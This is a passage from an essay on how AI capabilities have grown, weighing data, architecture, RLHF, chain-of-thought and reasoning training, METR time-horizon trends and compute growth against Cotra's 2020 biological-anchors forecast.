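The September experiment compares only transformers, so it leaves out the largest item in Gundlach's table. It also leaves out the second largest, the correction of Kaplan's mistake, because its designers looked for the best balance between model size and data for every combination. The remaining items in the table, mixture-of-experts and small refinements, give a 2.6-fold gain, which is not far from the September experiment's 3.7-fold. The two experiments therefore roughly agree about the items they share.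 Their results suggest that changes to the design and training method since 2019 have done little to make small models more efficient.

Larger models might give different results for both causes. A small model has little capacity to spare, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from poorer text too. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a big training run may have to repeat it many times. Forethought cites a study in which the benefit of filtering shrank as compute grew, until it was best not to filter at all. The recipes could help more at scale than the experiment shows, because several of their newer features are mainly meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, a problem that runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP seldom have.

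The benchmarks also favoured some kinds of data. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, did worse than models trained on the much smaller OpenWebText. Patents help little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English, and a coding test would probably have ranked the datasets differently.

### Whether most algorithmic progress is data progress

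A year before that experiment, Beren Millidge (2025) proposed a very similar one in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He suggested training an old recipe and a new recipe, each on both old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. He said his money would be "very substantially on the datasets", and his prediction was right at the scale of the September experiment.

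Millidge, an AI researcher, objected to forecasters dividing progress into compute and algorithms, and wanted a third term for data. His main example compares two open models, Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 and Alibaba's Qwen3 from 2025. They have nearly the same design and training set-up, but Qwen3 performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 learned from a larger dataset with a great deal of synthetic mathematics, code and question-answering. This synthetic material resembles the tests that people use to compare models.

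Millidge also pointed to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI laboratories. The laboratories were paying doctors and scientists to write questions and worked answers, and buying replicas of popular websites for models to practise on. Millidge admitted that his case rested on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He also thought algorithms were starting to matter more again in 2025, as reinforcement learning began to work well.

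Ho found the argument persuasive but incomplete. In Epoch AI's essay, he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which was released almost six years later. If software efficiency grew 10-fold a year, the later model's software should be about a million times as efficient, and the differences in design seem much too small to explain that. Better data would help explain the gap. Scale dependence would too, but it does not easily explain the most recent period, when models improved although training compute had not grown much. Ho was not sure that these explanations were enough, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data or on other models' outputs still found very fast progress.

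Gundlach was more sceptical. He looked at Andrej Karpathy's replications of GPT-2. The replication of the largest GPT-2 matched the original's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, after training on fewer than 30 billion tokens of a newer educational dataset, while OpenAI had probably used about 100 billion. The replication of the smallest GPT-2 needed about a tenth as many tokens as the original.

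But OpenAI had repeated GPT-2's small training dataset perhaps 10 or 20 times, while Karpathy used most of his text only once. OpenAI had probably also chosen a poor balance between model size and data. With more text and a better balance, it might have trained GPT-2 far more efficiently on text of the same quality. Gundlach estimated the gain from quality alone at 2-fold to 4-fold and concluded that "it is not the data, but how you use it". He was more willing to credit data for progress on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

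*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* looks at a later replication, nanochat, which matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. Karpathy put the original cost at about $43,000, so the price had fallen 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes suggested this breakdown:

6 (hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (engineering) × 8 (data) = 600

Without hardware, data would have a log share of 45%. But he offered the numbers only as a plausible story and chose them to fit the total, so they show only that a large role for data is possible.

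Much of this disagreement is about what to measure. The 22,000-fold estimate is about loss on standard texts, and Byrnes argued that better data reduces this loss only slightly, since training on mathematics problems does not make a model much better at predicting Wikipedia. The same training can raise benchmark scores enormously. Millidge had benchmarks in mind, so he could be right about them even if better data explains little of the 22,000-fold estimate. The most direct evidence for a large data effect, the 12-fold gain, also comes from benchmarks.

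Another part is about whether to count an improvement as data or as algorithms. One of Byrnes's readers argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely from games against itself, and few people would call that an advance in data collection. Paid experts' answers are easier to classify as data, but they became much more valuable once developers had a training method that could use them, so the improvement again came from both.

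### What a forecaster could have seen

In Gundlach's table, small refinements and mixture-of-experts together make up only an eighth of the log gain. Most of the rest came from one invention, the transformer. A single average rate can capture small refinements, but a forecaster in 2012 would have needed luck with the transformer's timing to predict the right rate for language algorithms.

The transformer's 9-fold saving in translation was obvious in 2017, but its future value was still hard to see. Researchers would have had to train both designs at several sizes and compare the slopes to discover that the advantage would keep growing, and most tests of new ideas used one size. Kaplan's mistake was even harder to spot, because correcting it was worth only about 20% at 10²⁰ FLOP and finding it took a series of large, expensive training runs. Experiments on small models can also lead researchers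 to overestimate an idea, since some ideas that look good at small sizes do nothing for large models.

The timing may have depended less on luck than this suggests. Forethought argues that a scale-dependent invention becomes easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had thought of the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM by a margin researchers could hardly miss. The delay would also have set progress back less than it seems, because the transformer would bring its full gain as soon as it was found. A forecaster who expected rapid growth in compute therefore had some reason to expect better-scaling designs to follow. But the argument assumes that somebody would have tried the right idea, which is easier to believe now that the transformer exists than it was in 2012.

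Forecasters had less excuse for leaving out data, which researchers in the 2012 survey had already named as a cause. They left it out partly because of how people measured progress. Hernandez and Brown trained every network on the same photographs, so their rate of improvement, which Cotra used in 2020, excluded the effect of better data by design. Later estimates included some of that effect but counted it as algorithmic progress, so a forecaster could get the total right without asking how long the supply of better text would last.

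Kokotajlo was an exception. He forecast that better data selection would bring a 10-fold gain between 2020 and 2025, which was close to the 12-fold gain in the September 2026 experiment, although that experiment used far smaller models than the ones he was writing about.

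## Gains made after pretraining: human feedback, prompting and reasoning

The experiments on designs and data cover only pretraining. After it, a model can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, because both often follow questions on the web. Developers have found several ways to get better results from such a model, most of them far cheaper than training a larger one.

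### Learning from comparisons between answers

RLHF relies on the fact that people can often recognise a good answer more easily than they can write down what makes it good. OpenAI used it in three steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which it released in 2022:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to thousands of prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The model wrote between four and nine answers to each of many other prompts, and contractors ranked them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score.
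3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model converts a difference in scores into a prediction about people. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible. In the third step, the language model learns to maximise

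r(y) − β · ln(π(y) ÷ π₀(y))

where y is an answer, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives it, and π₀(y) is the probability that it would have done so before the third step. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the earlier model, and β sets its weight. Without the penalty, training can produce strange answers that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model only approximates human judgment.

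OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 135 times as much pretraining compute. Taken literally, this comparison implies that RLHF had a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. But extra pretraining does little to make a model follow instructions, so almost any method that improves instruction-following will look equivalent to an enormous amount of pretraining.

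InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though OpenAI reduced the losses by mixing some ordinary pretraining back in. Prompting could also supply part of RLHF's benefit. Raters preferred the large InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. RLHF used less than 2% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, which leaves little room for learning new knowledge, so it mostly made existing ability usable.

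That still mattered a great deal, because an ability that only an expert can bring out with a careful prompt is of little use to most people. OpenAI trained ChatGPT by much the same method, and its success brought in customers and investors who helped pay for larger models. Because it increased spending, RLHF may have contributed more to progress than benchmark scores reflect.

### Working in steps and taking a vote

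A transformer does roughly the same amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little computation on a long problem if it has to answer immediately. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write the intermediate steps first, usually by showing it a few worked examples. The model can then build on those steps, and longer problems get more computation.

Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested this in 2022 on PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Eight worked examples raised its score on a set of school mathematics problems from 18% to 57%. The benefit grew with scale, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM had. Models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters gained little or did worse, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

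Another Google team added majority voting, in which PaLM wrote 40 solutions to each problem and the most common final answer was used. This raised the score to 74%. Voting helps when the model's wrong answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, the right one will nearly always win a vote of 40. But if the model gives the same wrong answer half the time, voting makes a correct final answer less likely.

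Neither method changes the model's parameters, so PaLM already had the ability to solve these problems. Anyone who judged it by its direct answers would have badly underestimated it. The same two methods helped a model based on PaLM beat a forecast for a harder mathematics benchmark that year.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues collected results of this kind and converted them into compute-equivalent gains, meaning the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount. They covered five types of improvement: prompting, tools, programs that organise a model's work, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training compute on the relevant benchmark, and some more than 20-fold. Any extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The researchers ran no experiments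 of their own. Each gain applies mainly to the tasks the method was designed for, so multiplying the gains together would exaggerate the total.

### Training models to reason

Developers train reasoning models to write useful steps instead of relying on a prompt to elicit them. The model works through a problem at length, and a program checks its final answer. In a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely, without anyone having to judge the reasoning.

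Reasoning training requires problems that the model sometimes solves. If every attempt fails, none is better than the rest, and the model learns nothing. This helps explain why the training would have been a waste of time on GPT-2, which could hardly ever have solved a problem worth learning from.

Mathematics problems are easy to check, but programming problems take more preparation. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a public collection built from 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to existing software. A change became a training problem only if at least one automatic test failed before the change and all the failing tests passed after it. Only 21,336 problems remained after this and other checks. DeepSeek used a similar number of coding problems, 24,667, to train its V3.2 model.

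OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. On problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, the model ranked in the 62nd percentile of human competitors, compared with the 11th for OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *Reasoning models beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 transformed the industry*.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Anson Ho and Arden Berg, 2025) estimates the compute-equivalent gain. Ho and Berg fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's non-reasoning models to their benchmark scores. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the curve implied that GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pretraining compute to match o1. A comparison of two Claude models on science and mathematics tests gave a central estimate of about 10-fold, with a range from no gain to 100-fold.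 The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the non-reasoning ones.

Ho and Berg thought the 10-fold gain from reasoning training was plausibly bigger than the transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That holds if the transformer's gain was 9.6-fold, the statistical estimate, but not if it was 352-fold, which Gundlach and colleagues got by extending their curves to larger models. The 10-fold figure is also uncertain, because it rests on few models and assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was simply Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

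### Better training or longer answers

Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could estimate how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer reasoning. Without extended reasoning, the model kept about half the gain on a logarithmic scale, which means training contributed about 3-fold and longer reasoning another 3-fold. This comparison does not fully separate the two, because even without extended reasoning the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one. Extended reasoning multiplied the token count by another 10 to 20.

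The philosopher Toby Ord attributes more of the improvement to longer answers than to the training itself. In an example from his essay *How well does RL scale?*, reinforcement learning noticeably improved a model at a fixed answer length, but the model gained much more from being able to make good use of answers about 30 times as long. He concluded from OpenAI's published results that increasing compute for reinforcement learning 10,000-fold gives about the same benefit as increasing compute per answer 100-fold (Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*).

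If that is right, the rapid gains from reinforcement learning cannot last, because they depended on starting with very little compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a 100-fold increase only doubles the total compute used for training. The next 100-fold increase multiplies the total by about 50, for the same benefit as making answers ten times as long. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The second point means that answers too expensive to sell one year may be cheap soon afterwards.

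It is harder to say whether reasoning training adds ability or makes existing ability usable, as RLHF mostly did. Imagine that a model gets each step of a problem right 95% of the time, and training raises this to 99%. If one wrong step ruins the answer, the chances of success are:

| Steps in the problem | At 95% per step | At 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |
| 500 | 1 in 140 billion | 0.7% |

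On the 100-step problem, the untrained model would succeed about once in 170 attempts. A patient user who could check the answers would find the correct one, so it is fair to say that the model already had the ability. On the 500-step problem, correct answers would be too rare for anyone to find, so in practice the training has created a new ability. Real models can also notice and correct their mistakes, and reasoning training seems to make them much better at this. So the longer the task, the less sense it makes to describe reasoning training as merely bringing out what pretraining had put in.

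### The change in METR's trend

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. METR researchers including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that its growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks.

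| Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The last figure is sensitive to the choice of tasks. With the older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, equivalent to 10-fold growth a year. Uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty in several ways and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although the horizons of individual models changed much more.

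A more serious possibility is that some doublings of the time horizon are easier than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily again beyond 30 minutes. The horizon rose from just under four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so models crossed the easy stretch just when progress appeared to speed up.

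This probably explains only part of the change. Between February and November 2025, well after the easy stretch, the longest time horizon METR measured rose from 60 to 320 minutes. It doubled about every 113 days, still much faster than the long-run trend, though both horizons have wide error bars.

Progress also sped up on other measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on four measures of ability, then tested how well each curve predicted the results of later models. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three measures, including METR's. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. On Epoch AI's general index of capabilities, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first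 reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

### How much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning

The dates do not quite fit the idea that reasoning models caused the change in trend. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, put the change in METR's data in February or March 2024, at least six months before o1-preview. In thousands of refits that left out random models, 95% of the estimated dates fell before mid-May 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the change to April 2024 on its own index but to October 2024 in METR's data.

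RLHF came too early to be the cause, since InstructGPT dates from 2022. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that developers were already using reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they released models that reason at length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at programming for a model without visible reasoning, though better training data for software work could also have helped. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, longer answers and more computation per answer all arrived within a few months, so their effects cannot be separated using the trend alone.

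Evidence from individual companies is more direct. Kourabi and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. On their account, 18 months of gains came from post-training alone. Ho and Berg, however, thought it very possible that o3 came from the newer GPT-4.1. Still, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*).

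Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it, and they credit larger pretraining runs with significant gains at Google, Anthropic and xAI. Companies with very different mixes of pretraining and post-training built models of similar ability, so no single percentage describes how much of recent progress came from reinforcement learning.

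More reinforcement learning has not produced sudden jumps either. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that it would raise METR's time horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

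*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. There was little sign of this by November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models are still improving rapidly on METR's tests, although their abilities are becoming harder to measure. The prediction about reinforcement learning could still be right, because METR thinks the extra speed at Anthropic since late 2025 came mostly from AI doing research, which could have hidden a slowdown in other causes.

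### Whether forecasters left these causes out

The research behind all these methods existed by 2017. That year Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated figure to do a backflip by having people compare short video clips about 900 times. Other DeepMind researchers trained a network to write out its reasoning for algebra problems before answering them. AlphaGo had already combined reinforcement learning with extra computation for each move.

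Before 2020, a forecaster who knew about these methods could have included a term for them, but would have had to guess its value. Training a simulated robot to do a backflip from human comparisons did not show that comparisons could make a small language model more useful than one 100 times larger. Chain-of-thought prompting did little for models below about 100 billion parameters, and no language model was that large until GPT-3 in 2020.

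Quantitative forecasts up to 2020 generally had no term for gains made after pretraining. Cotra used a single rate of algorithmic progress, based mainly on Hernandez and Brown's measurements. Those measurements leave out human feedback and count the computation used in training, not the computation used to produce each answer.

Judged at the level of detail at which it gave numbers, Cotra's model underestimated RLHF and reasoning training rather than leaving them out. They are new training methods, so her general rate of algorithmic progress should have covered them, but that rate was too low. A rate of improvement in training doesn't cover using 30 times as much computation on each answer, so her model did leave out this way of improving a finished system. Kokotajlo's 2021 story shows that a forecaster could include it as soon as a large language model existed.

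*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests why these methods were hard to fit into a forecast. It lists RLHF and reinforcement learning on checkable answers among the changes that matter but are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". That is a slight overstatement, because a small model with such training can match a larger one without it, and the ratio of their sizes measures the gain. But the ratio varies enormously between tasks. For InstructGPT, it was over 100 on raters' preferences and less than one on some standard tests.

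### How much the omission mattered

Scott Alexander thinks the arrival of reasoning models mattered little. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his review of Cotra's forecast on Astral Codex Ten, he calls it one of only two kinks in the history of AI. But it affected something Cotra was not measuring, and he thought it was probably too small to show up in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude of compute. Ho and Berg's 10-fold gain is one of those twelve orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, from 4-fold growth in training compute and 3-fold progress in algorithms, a single 10-fold gain brings AGI forward by about 11 months.

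The opposing view is that reasoning models gave developers a second way to make progress, so a single multiplier misses most of their effect. Developers used to improve a model mainly by making it larger and training it on more data. Now they can also extend its reinforcement learning and let it work longer on each question. On Epoch AI's index, two years at the faster rate add 28 points, which would have taken almost five years at the rate of models without reasoning. If reasoning caused the whole difference, it saved nearly three years instead of one, and the saving would keep growing while the faster rate lasted.

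Both views can be right about different forecasts. An error of one to three years is small in a forecast of AGI around 2050, and Alexander is right to look elsewhere for a larger mistake. But the same error can be as long as the whole forecast for someone predicting in 2023 what models would do by 2026. Alexander's argument is weakest if the second route keeps producing gains, because a faster rate eventually adds up to several orders of magnitude, though Ord's argument gives a reason to doubt that the gains will continue.

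Another objection is that the gains are narrow. Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, and those three lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. It found none on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Programs can also check the answers to METR's tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so METR's trend tracks the kind of work that suits reinforcement learning best.

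Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such trends with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, benchmark trends overestimated task length by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Part of the gap arises because real work is messier and depends on knowledge that benchmark tasks do not require, which is unrelated to reinforcement learning. But Naam found that the gap was growing, which suggests that benchmarks overstate the speed of progress as well as its level.

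Other evidence suggests that reasoning helps with a wider range of tasks. Ho and Berg found essentially no benefit from reasoning on only about 10% of the benchmarks on which Epoch AI had tested both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On most, scores improved by more than five percentage points. The exceptions included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken, but reasoning models did well on a test of original answers to open-ended questions. Benchmarks tend to have clear answers, though, so this sample favours reasoning models. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's, which avoids some of that bias. Kourabi and Patel report that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional on about 71% of GDPval's tasks, which come from 44 occupations.

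The gains therefore extend beyond mathematics and code, but they are largest there. This complicates forecasts of AI progress, because programming is a large part of AI research. A method that helped only with programming could still speed up that research, including the search for methods that work on tasks whose results are harder to check.

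## Forecast and actual growth in hardware, spending and algorithms

Cotra's 2020 forecast, like several that built on it, depends on how fast computing gets cheaper, budgets rise and algorithms improve. There is now enough data to check the forecast rates for hardware and spending quite closely. The rate for algorithms is harder to check because researchers still disagree about how fast algorithms have improved.

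### A billion-fold increase in training compute

Anyone who knows what equipment a developer used can estimate a model's training compute:

training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that training actually achieves, often about a third. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez used this method, along with a more direct count of operations, in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. Their article was the source of the graph that Gruetzemacher and colleagues showed to people at AI conferences. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10¹² operations per second, so it used

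2 × (1.58 × 10¹²) × 475,000 × 0.33 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Epoch AI puts the largest known training run, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times the compute used to train AlexNet just under 13 years earlier, an average increase of 5-fold a year.

### Cheaper computing, higher spending and longer runs

Manufacturers designed graphics processors (GPUs) to draw images for video games by doing many simple calculations at once, and training a neural network needs the same kind of arithmetic. Few machine-learning researchers used GPUs before 2012. From 2012 to 2014 most large projects ran on one to eight of them, and from 2014 to 2016 on 10 to 100, each about five times as fast as the earlier ones. Google then built its own chips for neural networks. Amodei and Hernandez attributed some of the growth in compute to better chips, but more of it to researchers who found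 ways to use many chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

Chips also became faster by doing less precise arithmetic. An ordinary FLOP uses 32 bits for each number, but neural networks can often learn with fewer. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with 16-bit numbers, which take half the memory and allow faster calculation. Lohn and Musser (2022) found in *AI and Compute* that Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, offered only 5% more 32-bit operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor. But with lower precision, Nvidia's newest chips could train networks two to three times faster than its 2017 ones.

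Measures of training compute count a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one, so the gain from lower precision appears as cheaper hardware, even though researchers had to learn to train networks on rounded numbers. A forecaster who extrapolated from the price of 32-bit arithmetic would have missed it. In 2022, Lohn and Musser thought lower precision was close to its practical limit. Computation has kept getting cheaper since then. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023.

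Higher spending has contributed much more than cheaper chips to the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated that the cost of a training run grew by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year between 2009 and 2022. Training compute grew by about 0.6 orders of magnitude a year over nearly the same period, so spending accounted for roughly five sixths of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude. Since 2020, the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold, which implies that the price of computing fell by a factor of about 1.4 each year.

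Part of the increase in spending comes from longer training runs, which use the chips for more time. Epoch AI found that the length of the leading runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Dividing the 3.5-fold yearly growth in cost by 1.4 gives 2.5-fold yearly growth in spending per day of training.

| Source of growth since 2020 | Growth per year | Log share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | 1.4-fold | 22% |
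| Longer runs | 1.4-fold | 21% |
| Higher spending per day of training | 2.5-fold | 57% |
| All training compute | 5-fold | 100% |

Splitting the growth in training compute into physical quantities gives a similar result. Epoch AI estimated that, since 2018, the number of chips used had grown 1.69-fold a year, the length of training runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give about 3.6-fold growth a year. This is slightly below the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because Epoch AI does not have all three figures for every model.

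Training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are uneconomic, and expects the leading runs to reach that length around 2027.

### How long people expected the trend to last

Amodei and Hernandez estimated from 15 systems that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) used 123 systems and found that it had doubled about every six months since 2010 and about every 21 months before that. They thought a separate group of very large models, whose compute grew more slowly, had appeared in late 2015, but this group contained fewer than 20 models.

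| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez, 2018 | Largest systems, 2012 to 2018 | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | All milestone systems, 2010 to 2022 | 5.6 months | 4.4-fold |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large systems, 2015 to 2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time, 2018 to 2024 | 5.8 months | 4.2-fold |
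| Epoch AI, 2026 | Leading language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

Much of the difference comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing itself. It used a very large amount of compute for 2017, mostly for those games, and was the last and largest system in OpenAI's analysis. Epoch AI leaves it out of its preferred estimate because including it makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards.

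Extending the 3.4-month doubling trend from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, roughly 4,500 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Growth of 4-fold a year from GPT-3 gives 10²⁵ FLOP, half the estimate, but Epoch AI chose that rate after seeing the later models. Using only models released before GPT-3, it found growth rates of 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, depending on which models it counted. Those rates give between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a range that includes the estimate.

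Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a US House committee in 2018 that he expected the faster trend to continue for five more years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called this a bold prediction. If compute grew tenfold a year and its price fell at historical rates, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, it would reach $20 billion within 3.5 to 4.5 years, about as much as Amazon or Google spent on all its research in a year. The US government could sustain the trend for five or six years by spending 1% of GDP. A sudden 1,000-fold fall in the price of computing would add only three or four years.

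The trend ended before it reached any of these limits. Alex Lyzhov pointed out in *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (2021) that the compute used in the largest training run had less than doubled in three years, after doubling about ten times in the previous three. If the trend had continued, the largest model would have needed around 100 times as much compute as GPT-3. Lyzhov described this as a severe slowdown, but his comparison started from AlphaGo Zero, and compute has grown quickly since GPT-3.

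Lohn and Musser made the financial argument again in 2022. They calculated that if computing used for training kept doubling every 3.4 months, by June 2026 the largest model would cost more to train than the US economy produces in a year. Halving the price of computing every two years would delay this by only 11 months. They also expected shortages of chips and trouble coordinating so many processors. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it had not already, and that progress would come to depend more on algorithms and specialised applications than on scale.

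These critics were right that compute could not keep growing 11.5-fold a year, but that pace had already ended when Lohn and Musser wrote. Growth of 4-fold or 5-fold a year was affordable for much longer and has continued. Anyone who took their warnings to mean that compute could contribute little more to progress would have missed the main cause of growth over the next four years.

### How Cotra got from compute to a date

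Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, when she wrote her report. It asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), by Scott Alexander, explains the calculation in five steps:

1. Estimate how much computing the human brain does. Cotra used about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumed that an equally capable AI would need ten times as much.
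2. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such an AI with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that amount each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Convert it to dollars, using a falling price of computing.
5. Find the year in which the cost drops to what some developer would pay.

The second step is the least certain. Cotra considered six answers, which she called biological anchors because most of them start from the brain or from evolution. Three assume that the AI is a neural network about the size of the brain, and differ in how long it has to work before it gets feedback on its performance.

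| Anchor | Training compute, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, feedback after minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, feedback after hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, feedback after years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Network with as many parameters as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

The childhood anchor multiplies the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second by the billion or so seconds it takes to grow up. The anchors' weights add up to 90%, and Epoch AI explains that Cotra kept the other 10% for the possibility that they are all much too low.

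The most heavily weighted anchor is 10³³ FLOP. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, so training would have cost $10¹⁶, far more than the world economy produces in a year. Cotra expected algorithms to cut the compute needed about 10-fold every decade and the price of computing to halve every 2.5 years. By 2041, the compute needed would fall 126-fold and the price of computing 340-fold, bringing the cost down to about $230 billion. She also expected the largest budget for a training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, reaching about $256 billion in 2041. On this anchor, transformative AI therefore becomes affordable in 2041.

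The anchors that require more compute make the overall forecast later. With all six, the model gives a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 two years later.

A 10-fold error in estimating the compute needed would change the date in this example by less than three years, but errors in growth rates compound.

### Cotra's inputs and what happened

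Cotra projected in 2020 that by 2025 a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and someone would spend $1 billion on a single training run. Together these figures imply a largest run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶, so the forecast was close, at about 20% too low.

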